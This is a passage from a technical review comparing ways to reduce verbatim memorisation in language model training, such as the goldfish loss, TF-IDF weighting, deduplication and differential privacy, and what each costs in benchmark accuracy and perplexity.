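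The benchmarks were also standard ones, including ARC-Easy, PIQA and BoolQ, so stable scores are little evidence that a model still recalls obscure facts. Some of Zhang and Emami's other results suggest that memorisation pressure affects factual recall. Given "The capital of France is", GPT-2 continued with a vague remark about an important European city at $\alpha=0$ and with "Paris" at $\alpha=1$. Among ordinary training passages, the loss on rare ones fell the most, by 7.1 compared with 5.2 for common ones. One example and a change in training loss are weak evidence, but they suggest a link between memorisation and rare knowledge.

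### Abilities the comparisons left out

Every benchmark that Hans's and Xu's teams used is multiple choice. None requires the model to answer factual questions in its own words, write programs or work through mathematics. MMLU covers specialist knowledge and some mathematics, but the models scored near chance on it. Apertus has scores for code and mathematics, but there is no standard version to compare it with. The risk from masking differs between these abilities.

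The theoretical case that suppressing memorisation harms knowledge is strongest for rare facts, but the expected harm is small at $k=50$. Multiple-choice questions could also hide some of it, since the model doesn't have to produce the answer.

**Long names, numbers and formulas** are at risk because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. The table of answer lengths above shows how quickly the risk grows with length. A large $h$ protects a name that appears in many contexts, but not an identification number that always follows the same words.

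Suppressing memorisation is meant to reduce a model's ability to quote text exactly, but not every user will want that. Zhang and Emami list sacred texts, standard legal clauses and dosage instructions among the things people may need word for word. The training loss treats a dosage warning copied across a thousand websites the same as a copyrighted article.

**Code.** Most tokens in a program are easy to predict from those before them, so masking them does little harm but also does little to stop recitation. Hans and colleagues suggest that developers might mask such text more heavily than in the paper's experiments, which would remove more of the training signal. A model should still learn the function names in a popular library, because they appear in thousands of different programs. Function names in an obscure library are like rare facts, and a program that gets one wrong won't run.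 The HumanEval score of Apertus 1.5 shows that the loss at $k=50$ doesn't prevent a model from learning to program.

Merullo's edit damaged arithmetic more than any other useful ability. Simple sums appear in many contexts, so the goldfish loss's mask should rarely hide a sum's answer in all of them. If the goldfish loss harms arithmetic, it is more likely because arithmetic and memorisation share mechanisms than because the mask hid the answers, and only a matched comparison would reveal this.

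Testing for the loss of rare facts takes less compute, because it needs only one model. The mask is fixed, so anyone with the training text and the hash function can work out which answers it covered, and compare the model's accuracy on those with its accuracy on the rest. Both groups of questions go to the same model, so differences between training runs can't affect the result. The mask ignores content, so the two groups should be equally difficult, and testing a standard model on both could confirm this.

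The 1.1B goldfish models that Hans's team released would suit this test because they were trained on the 2,000 repeated Wikipedia passages. Five questions about each passage, each with a one-token answer, would give 10,000 questions. At $k=4$, the mask would have covered about 2,500 of the answers. If the model got about 30% of the questions right, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between masked and unmasked answers would be 1.1 points, so the test could usually detect a three-point drop on the masked facts.

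At $k=50$, the mask would cover only about 200 of 10,000 answers, and the test could usually detect a drop of about nine points on those questions. A drop of that size would lower the overall score by less than 0.2 points, far too little for any of the published comparisons to have detected.

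## Do other ways of suppressing memorisation cost more?

Differential privacy almost certainly reduces downstream capability more than the goldfish loss does. The evidence is too limited to rank the other methods. Most of them left benchmark accuracy roughly unchanged, as the goldfish loss did, but several experiments used small models, covered only fine-tuning, or measured something other than verbatim recall. In at least one comparison, several methods raised perplexity by more than the goldfish loss did at $k=50$, where the largest increase was 1.3%.

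### Reweighting tokens

The goldfish loss gives each token a weight of one or zero. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, keep every token in the loss but vary the weights. TF-IDF is a formula that search engines have long used to find the distinctive words in a document. It multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the document by a measure of how few other documents contain it:

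$$w'_i=\text{tf}_i\times\left[\log\frac{1+N}{1+\text{df}_i}+1\right]$$

Here $\text{tf}_i$ is the number of times the token occurs in its own sequence, and $\text{df}_i$ is how many of the last $N$ sequences contain it. The software then rescales the weights to average 1. With 8 sequences per batch and a memory of 16 batches, $N$ is 128, so the factor in brackets ranges from 1 for a token found in every sequence to 5.2 for a token found in only one.

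The aim is to make the model learn informative words instead of exact wording. But the first factor can give common words more weight than names that appear once. If "the" occurs 12 times in a passage, each occurrence has a weight of 12 before rescaling, while a surname that occurs once has a weight of 5.2. This weighting might hinder recitation, but it would also weaken the model's knowledge of rare facts.

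Li and colleagues tested the method only in fine-tuning. They trained five pretrained models on 20,000 sequences of varied text, plus 100 Wikipedia passages repeated ten times each. They used LoRA for all five, which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. They also ran a version that updated all the weights, but only for the smallest model.

The table shows the average length of the longest exact copy in each continuation, perplexity on WikiText, and the share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a supplied passage.

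| Model | Longest copy, standard | Longest copy, TF-IDF | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, TF-IDF | SQuAD, standard | SQuAD, TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaMA 1.1B, all weights | 8.30 | 3.50 | 20.94 | 16.06 | 79.00 | 78.40 |
| TinyLLaMA 1.1B, LoRA | 3.23 | 3.22 | 25.58 | 23.59 | 24.63 | 23.91 |
| Pythia 1.4B, LoRA | 2.44 | 2.07 | 17.23 | 18.36 | 54.59 | 54.26 |
| GPT-J 6B, LoRA | 4.46 | 3.55 | 18.80 | 17.59 | 57.51 | 56.48 |
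| Llama-2 7B, LoRA | 3.48 | 2.98 | 10.86 | 10.65 | 88.61 | 87.46 |
| Llama-2 13B, LoRA | 3.90 | 3.17 | 10.35 | 10.28 | 89.33 | 87.92 |

In the LoRA runs, the standard models had barely memorised anything. Two unrelated English texts can easily share three or four tokens in a row, so a fall in the average from 3.9 to 3.2 tokens is weak evidence. The run that updated all the weights is more informative, because the average fell by 58% and the longest copy fell from 128 tokens to 18. So the main evidence for the method comes from one model with 1.1 billion parameters.

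Perplexity improved in five of the six comparisons, but the repeated passages came from the same Wikipedia collection as the test text. The improvement may only reflect the standard models overfitting to those passages.

The SQuAD scores suggest a small drop in capability. Li and colleagues consider the differences to be within noise, but the TF-IDF model scored lower in all six comparisons. If the loss had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of six results in the same direction would be about 3%. SQuAD's test set has 10,570 questions, so the 1.41-point drop at 13B is 3.2 standard errors, or fewer if we allow for questions that share a passage. A score that gives partial credit for overlapping words fell by at most 0.5 points, and it rose for two of the models. The models therefore seem to have found the right part of the passage about as often, but to have been slightly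 worse at giving the exact words.

None of this shows how the weights would affect pretraining. The team warns that giving function words less weight could make a new model learn grammar more slowly.

### Corrupting the input

Random-token replacement swaps some of the tokens a model reads for random ones but still has it predict every token, whereas the goldfish loss leaves the input unchanged and skips some tokens as targets. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, replaced 15% of the input tokens.

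Replacement has a built-in cost, because the model learns to distrust its context. Suppose "you" follows "thank" 90% of the time and makes up 1% of all words. If there is a 15% chance that "thank" is a random insertion, the best prediction for "you" is

$$0.85\times 0.90+0.15\times 0.01\approx 0.77$$

On clean text, where "thank" is always genuine, this prediction is too uncertain. More generally, replacement pulls predictions towards the average frequencies of words, which does the most harm where the next word is easy to predict.

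To separate this harm from the benefit, Shin and Kim used artificial text in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. This let them calculate the entropy rate, which is the lowest loss any model can reach on new text from this source. They then split the final loss on new text into that minimum plus three other terms. The table shows the result for a source of medium predictability, after about 65 passes over the same 2 million symbols.

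| Part of the final loss, in nats | Without replacement | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate | 5.02 | 5.02 |
| Extra loss that remains with abundant data | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Extra loss at the best point of training on limited data | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Rise in loss after that point | 4.78 | 2.02 |
| Total | 10.08 | 7.32 |

With abundant data, replacement raised the loss on all three sources tested, by 0.02 to 0.05 nats. This is close to the 0.04 nats estimated above for the goldfish loss at $k=4$. With heavily repeated data, replacement removed more than half of the rise in loss from overtraining.

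Shin and Kim call that rise the memorisation term, but it doesn't measure recitation. Replacement made recitation more common on all three sources. On the source in the table, the share of 50-symbol training passages that the model could reproduce exactly went up from 55% to 79%. The method is therefore a poor choice for a developer who wants to prevent copying because of copyright concerns.

The results on real text also depend on repetition. The team trained models with 336 million parameters on small sets of Korean and Japanese web text. After about 22 passes, replacement lowered the final loss by 0.9 and 1.1 nats, but it lowered the minimum loss during training by less than 0.1. In runs of only two passes, it raised the minimum loss by 0.06 nats in both languages. On Korean text, it removed 35% of the late rise in loss at 336 million parameters, compared with 53% at 134 million. Large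 developers use much of their text only once or a few times, so replacement would be more likely to raise their loss than to lower it. The experiments included no benchmarks.

### Changing the order of prediction

Fill-in-the-middle training cuts a document into a beginning, a middle and an end, and moves the middle to the last position, so that the model learns to fill a gap from the text on both sides. Developers mostly use it for coding models. If the cuts change each time a document recurs, the words appear in a different order each time, which might hinder memorisation.

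von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, made a matched comparison at 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 103 billion tokens of web text and repeated book excerpts. They rearranged half of the web documents and all of the excerpts. At 3B, they then gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 32 exactly. This probability was at least 0.1% for 3,279 of about 337,000 passages with ordinary training and for 2,230 with fill-in-the-middle.

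That is a reduction of about a third, far less than the goldfish loss achieves. But for the most repeated excerpts, which appeared 128 times, the fill-in-the-middle model could reproduce more 32-token passages than the ordinary model.

Average accuracy across the seven benchmarks that Xu's team used was slightly lower for the fill-in-the-middle model, by 0.3 points at 1B and 0.1 points at 3B. WikiText perplexity rose by 0.4% at 1B, from 26.19 to 26.30, and by 6.9% at 3B, from 25.25 to 26.98. The goldfish loss showed the opposite pattern, with perplexity worse at 1B and better at 3B. Both experiments had only one pair of models per size, so neither pattern is reliable evidence of how the effect changes with size.

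### Storing repeated text where it can be removed

In 2025, Ghosal and colleagues proposed memorisation sinks, a method that tries to control where a model stores memorised passages rather than prevent memorisation. It divides the model's neurons, the units inside each layer, into a shared group that is always active and a reserve. Each training sequence has an identifier that switches on the same small set of reserve neurons every time the sequence appears.

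Later training on other text tends to overwrite details of a passage that the model stores in the shared neurons. The reserve neurons for that passage are inactive during most other training, so what they store survives. Over many repetitions of the passage, its exact wording should therefore collect in the reserve, while general knowledge collects in the shared neurons. The developer switches off the reserve before releasing the model.

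Ghosal's team tested this method on models of about a billion parameters and reported that it isolated memorised text while the models still generalised well. If this result holds in larger models, the method would have an advantage over masking, because the shared neurons can learn from every token. Near-duplicates are probably a weakness, as they are for the goldfish loss. An edited copy of an article needs the same identifier as the original. Otherwise, the model will store the two in different places and may learn their common wording in the shared neurons.

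### Removing duplicates

Deduplication is the oldest of these methods and the easiest to justify. In 2022, Katherine Lee and colleagues at Google trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on a large web collection, with and without its repeated passages. As mentioned earlier, deduplication reduced memorised output tenfold. It did not worsen perplexity on held-out text, and the models needed less training because they no longer trained on copies.

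We would expect this if most copies teach a model little. Xiong and colleagues also report that Kandpal's team found that memorisation rises faster than the number of copies. Removing the most repeated passages therefore prevents a disproportionate amount of recitation.

Deduplication can't prevent all memorisation, because it misses some near-duplicates and large models can memorise some text after training on it once. But developers can combine it with the other methods, for example by removing duplicates first and then using the goldfish loss on the remaining text.

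### Moving sensitive text deeper into the sequence

Xu and colleagues tested another way to suppress memorisation, which exploits their models' dependence on the start of a sequence for recall. They replaced the first 4,000 of 8,192 tokens in repeated book sequences with text from randomly chosen books, which moved the repeated passage to a later position.

| | 1B standard | 1B displaced | 8B standard | 8B displaced |
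|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rouge-L after 128 exposures | 0.744 | 0.181 | 0.965 | 0.181 |
| WikiText perplexity | 18.71 | 22.31 | 13.15 | 15.71 |
| HellaSwag | 40.43 | 41.13 | 49.74 | 49.41 |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.36 | 31.83 | 42.24 | 42.06 |
| ARC-Easy | 68.10 | 68.73 | 75.97 | 75.88 |
| PIQA | 71.00 | 71.93 | 75.52 | 75.79 |
| WinoGrande | 53.91 | 55.01 | 61.88 | 61.09 |
| Average of the five tests | 53.36 | 53.73 | 61.07 | 60.85 |

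Recall fell to the level of unrelated text at both sizes, and average accuracy hardly changed. The table leaves out CommonsenseQA and MMLU, on which all the models scored near chance. The match is not quite exact, because the displaced passages appeared up to 256 times and the standard ones up to 128. The goldfish loss suppressed recall less in the same series of experiments, where Rouge-L stayed below 0.4 but rose with model size and repetition.

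The rise in perplexity, 19% (about 0.18 nats) at both sizes, is harder to dismiss. The Chinchilla formula with the 2022 constants predicts the same increase in loss from training on about 20 billion tokens instead of 83 billion. But a model trained on a quarter of the text should do clearly worse on HellaSwag, and these models did not. The rise is therefore probably specific to how they handle WikiText. One possible cause is that the altered sequences jump between books without a marker, which could teach a model to rely less on earlier text. However, these sequences made up only about 2% of the data.

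Displacement made generated text less repetitive. When the standard 8B model continued a book passage it had trained on once, 25% of the tokens were distinct, a sign that it was getting stuck in loops. The displaced model's output had 47% distinct tokens, closer to the 54% in real books.

Displacement offers no guarantee against a determined attacker, because the model still stores much of the displaced text. Xu and colleagues' prompts began directly with the book text. Adding several thousand tokens of filler before the passage would restore its position in training and might recover more text. The team also tested only the most probable continuation, not random sampling or beam search.

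### Diluting the text or placing it early

Two other methods change only how much other text the model reads, and when. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues tested both with a family of models built to study memorisation. They inserted book passages, biographies, conversations and test questions into ordinary web text, up to 256 times each. The core models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with and without the insertions.

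Dilution means keeping the number of copies fixed while adding more text around them. A passage repeated 256 times recurs about every 400 million tokens in the smaller dataset and every 2 billion in the larger one, which has 500 billion tokens. On nearly all the team's tests, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies when the model trained on the larger dataset. Apertus's training data was 30 times larger still, so it is harder to tell how much of its low recall came from the goldfish loss rather than dilution.

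Dilution is the one method that should make a model better, because it means training on more text. Among the 1B models without insertions, the one trained on 500 billion tokens scored 37% on ARC-Challenge and 66% on ARC-Easy, compared with 33% and 61% for the one trained on 100 billion. The larger run required five times as much text and computing. A developer who already uses all the good text available can't dilute any further.

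Dilution also leaves detectable traces of the training passages. Wei and colleagues ran membership inference attacks on the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens. An attack based on loss ranked a passage from the training data above one that was not in it 54% of the time for passages inserted once, 73% for 16 copies and 99.6% for 64 copies. Guessing would score 50%.

For the second method, the team trained 1B models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the sensitive text during only part of training. The finished model did not retain text inserted only in the first quarter, but it memorised more when the insertions were all in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Placing sensitive text early requires no extra computing, but the model probably forgets the content as well as the wording, since the insertions included biographies and factual questions. By contrast, a goldfish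 model at $k=4$ still produced text close in meaning to the passages it could not recite. Early placement may therefore be a poor choice for text that a developer wants the model to learn from.

Wei and colleagues also found no loss of general ability in the models that trained on the insertions, where repeated text made up 0.08% of the data or less. Suppressing that text to free capacity therefore could not have helped much. Repeated text made up 2% of the data in Xu's experiments, and the harm could be greater at that level.

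### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. Imagine two training runs on the same data, except that one of them leaves out a single sequence. For any possible outcome, such as a model that prints a certain phone number, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{outcome with the sequence})\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{outcome without it})+\delta$$

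A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. At $\varepsilon=2$, the probability of any outcome when the sequence is included is at most 7.4 times its probability without the sequence, plus $\delta$.

The usual way to achieve this is to change how the model updates its parameters. In ordinary training, the software calculates a gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters to reduce the loss, averaged over a batch of sequences. Private training adds two steps:

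$$\text{update}=\frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\sigma C z\right]$$

The software first calculates a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the $B$ sequences and clips it, which means shortening it to a limit $C$ if it is longer than that. If the limit is 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to 1 and one of length 0.5 stays as it is. The software then adds random noise to hide whether any one sequence was in the batch. The noise uses a list $z$ of random numbers, one per parameter, and $\sigma$ sets their size.

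Both steps slow learning. Clipping most affects sequences with large gradients, which are often unusual texts that the model predicts badly. Noise is added to every parameter, so in a model with a billion parameters its total length is about $\sqrt{10^9}$, or roughly 32,000, times $\sigma C$. With $\sigma=1$ and a batch of 1,000 sequences, the useful part of the update has a length of at most $1{,}000\,C$, so the noise is over 30 times as long. With 500,000 sequences, the useful part could be up to 16 times as long as the noise, though it would normally be much less because the gradients partly cancel. Private training therefore needs very large batches and much more computing for the same progress.

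Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, has one billion parameters and was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, with $\varepsilon$ of at most 2. Google prompted it with 50-token openings from training documents and detected no memorisation in the 50 tokens that followed. The table compares its approximate scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size. TriviaQA is the only test in the table that requires the model to write its answer.

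| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39% | 62% | −23 |
| ARC-Easy | 52% | 73% | −21 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26% | 38% | −12 |
| PIQA | 68% | 74% | −6 |
| TriviaQA | 11% | 40% | −29 |

VaultGemma and Gemma 3 trained on different data, and Gemma 3 also learned from a larger model's predictions, so privacy does not account for the whole gap. But gaps of this size are far larger than the half-point differences discussed above. Xu's standard 1B model, trained on only 83 billion tokens, scored 52% on HellaSwag with length normalisation and 71% on PIQA, though the test settings were different. Google described VaultGemma's usefulness as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

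### Why a guarantee costs more

The goldfish loss only has to interrupt long recitations, and masking one token in fifty ($k=50$) is often enough. The model can still learn from the other 49 without restriction. Differential privacy limits what the model can learn from every token of every sequence, including the vast majority of sequences that nobody would ever extract.

Differential privacy also stops a model from learning rare facts that appear in only one training sequence. Suppose a random ten-digit phone number appears in one sequence. A model that never trained on it would produce the number with probability one in ten billion. At $\varepsilon=2$, training on that sequence can raise the probability to at most 7.4 in ten billion, plus $\delta$. The model learns essentially nothing about the number, which is the purpose of the guarantee. But the same limit applies to the founder of a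 village or the date of a minor battle if only one sequence mentions it. By contrast, with the goldfish loss at $k=50$, the model has a 98% chance of training normally on a one-token fact.

VaultGemma's largest deficit was on TriviaQA, which fits this explanation, though a generally weaker model would also do badly there.

Differential privacy and the goldfish loss protect different text. A differential privacy guarantee for single sequences weakens quickly with repetition, because $m$ copies of a passage multiply $\varepsilon$ by $m$. With ten copies, an $\varepsilon$ of 2 becomes 20, and $e^{20}$ is about 485 million, so the formal limit is almost meaningless. The goldfish loss is mainly useful for such repeated passages. Among these methods, only differential privacy provides the guarantee a developer might need for medical records. For a developer who mainly wants to stop a model from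 reciting popular books, it would sacrifice a lot of capability for a guarantee that is weak on repeated text.

### The methods side by side

The capability losses below come from different models and tests, so the table can't be used to rank the methods precisely. "Matched comparison" describes the evidence on capability loss, not on recall.

| Method | What it prevents | Largest size tested for cost | Measured cost | Matched comparison |
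|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish loss, k = 50 | Long verbatim recitation | 8B | No clear loss of accuracy; perplexity from 1.3% worse to 5.4% better | Yes, one pair per size |
| TF-IDF weighting | Some copying after fine-tuning | 13B; 1.1B with all weights updated | 0.3 to 1.4 points on SQuAD | Yes, in fine-tuning only |
| Random-token replacement | Overfitting to repeated data, but not recitation | 336M | 0.02 to 0.05 nats with abundant artificial data | Yes, for loss only |
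| Fill-in-the-middle | Some long exact continuations | 3B | Perplexity 0.4% worse at 1B and 6.9% worse at 3B; accuracy nearly unchanged | Yes, one pair per size |
| Memorisation sinks | Recitation, after removal of the reserve neurons | About 1B | Little, according to its designers | Yes |
| Deduplication | Recitation of repeated text | 1.5B | None found | Yes |
| Displacement within the sequence | Recitation from ordinary prompts | 8B | Perplexity 19% worse; accuracy nearly unchanged | Nearly; the repetition counts differ |
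| Dilution | Some recall at a given number of copies | 8B | Five times the text and computing, with higher accuracy | No; the amount of training differs |
| Early placement | Recall of text from early in training | 1B | None established; probably loses the content too | No |
| Differential privacy | Strong influence from any single sequence | 1B | 6 to 29 points below an ordinary model of similar size | No |
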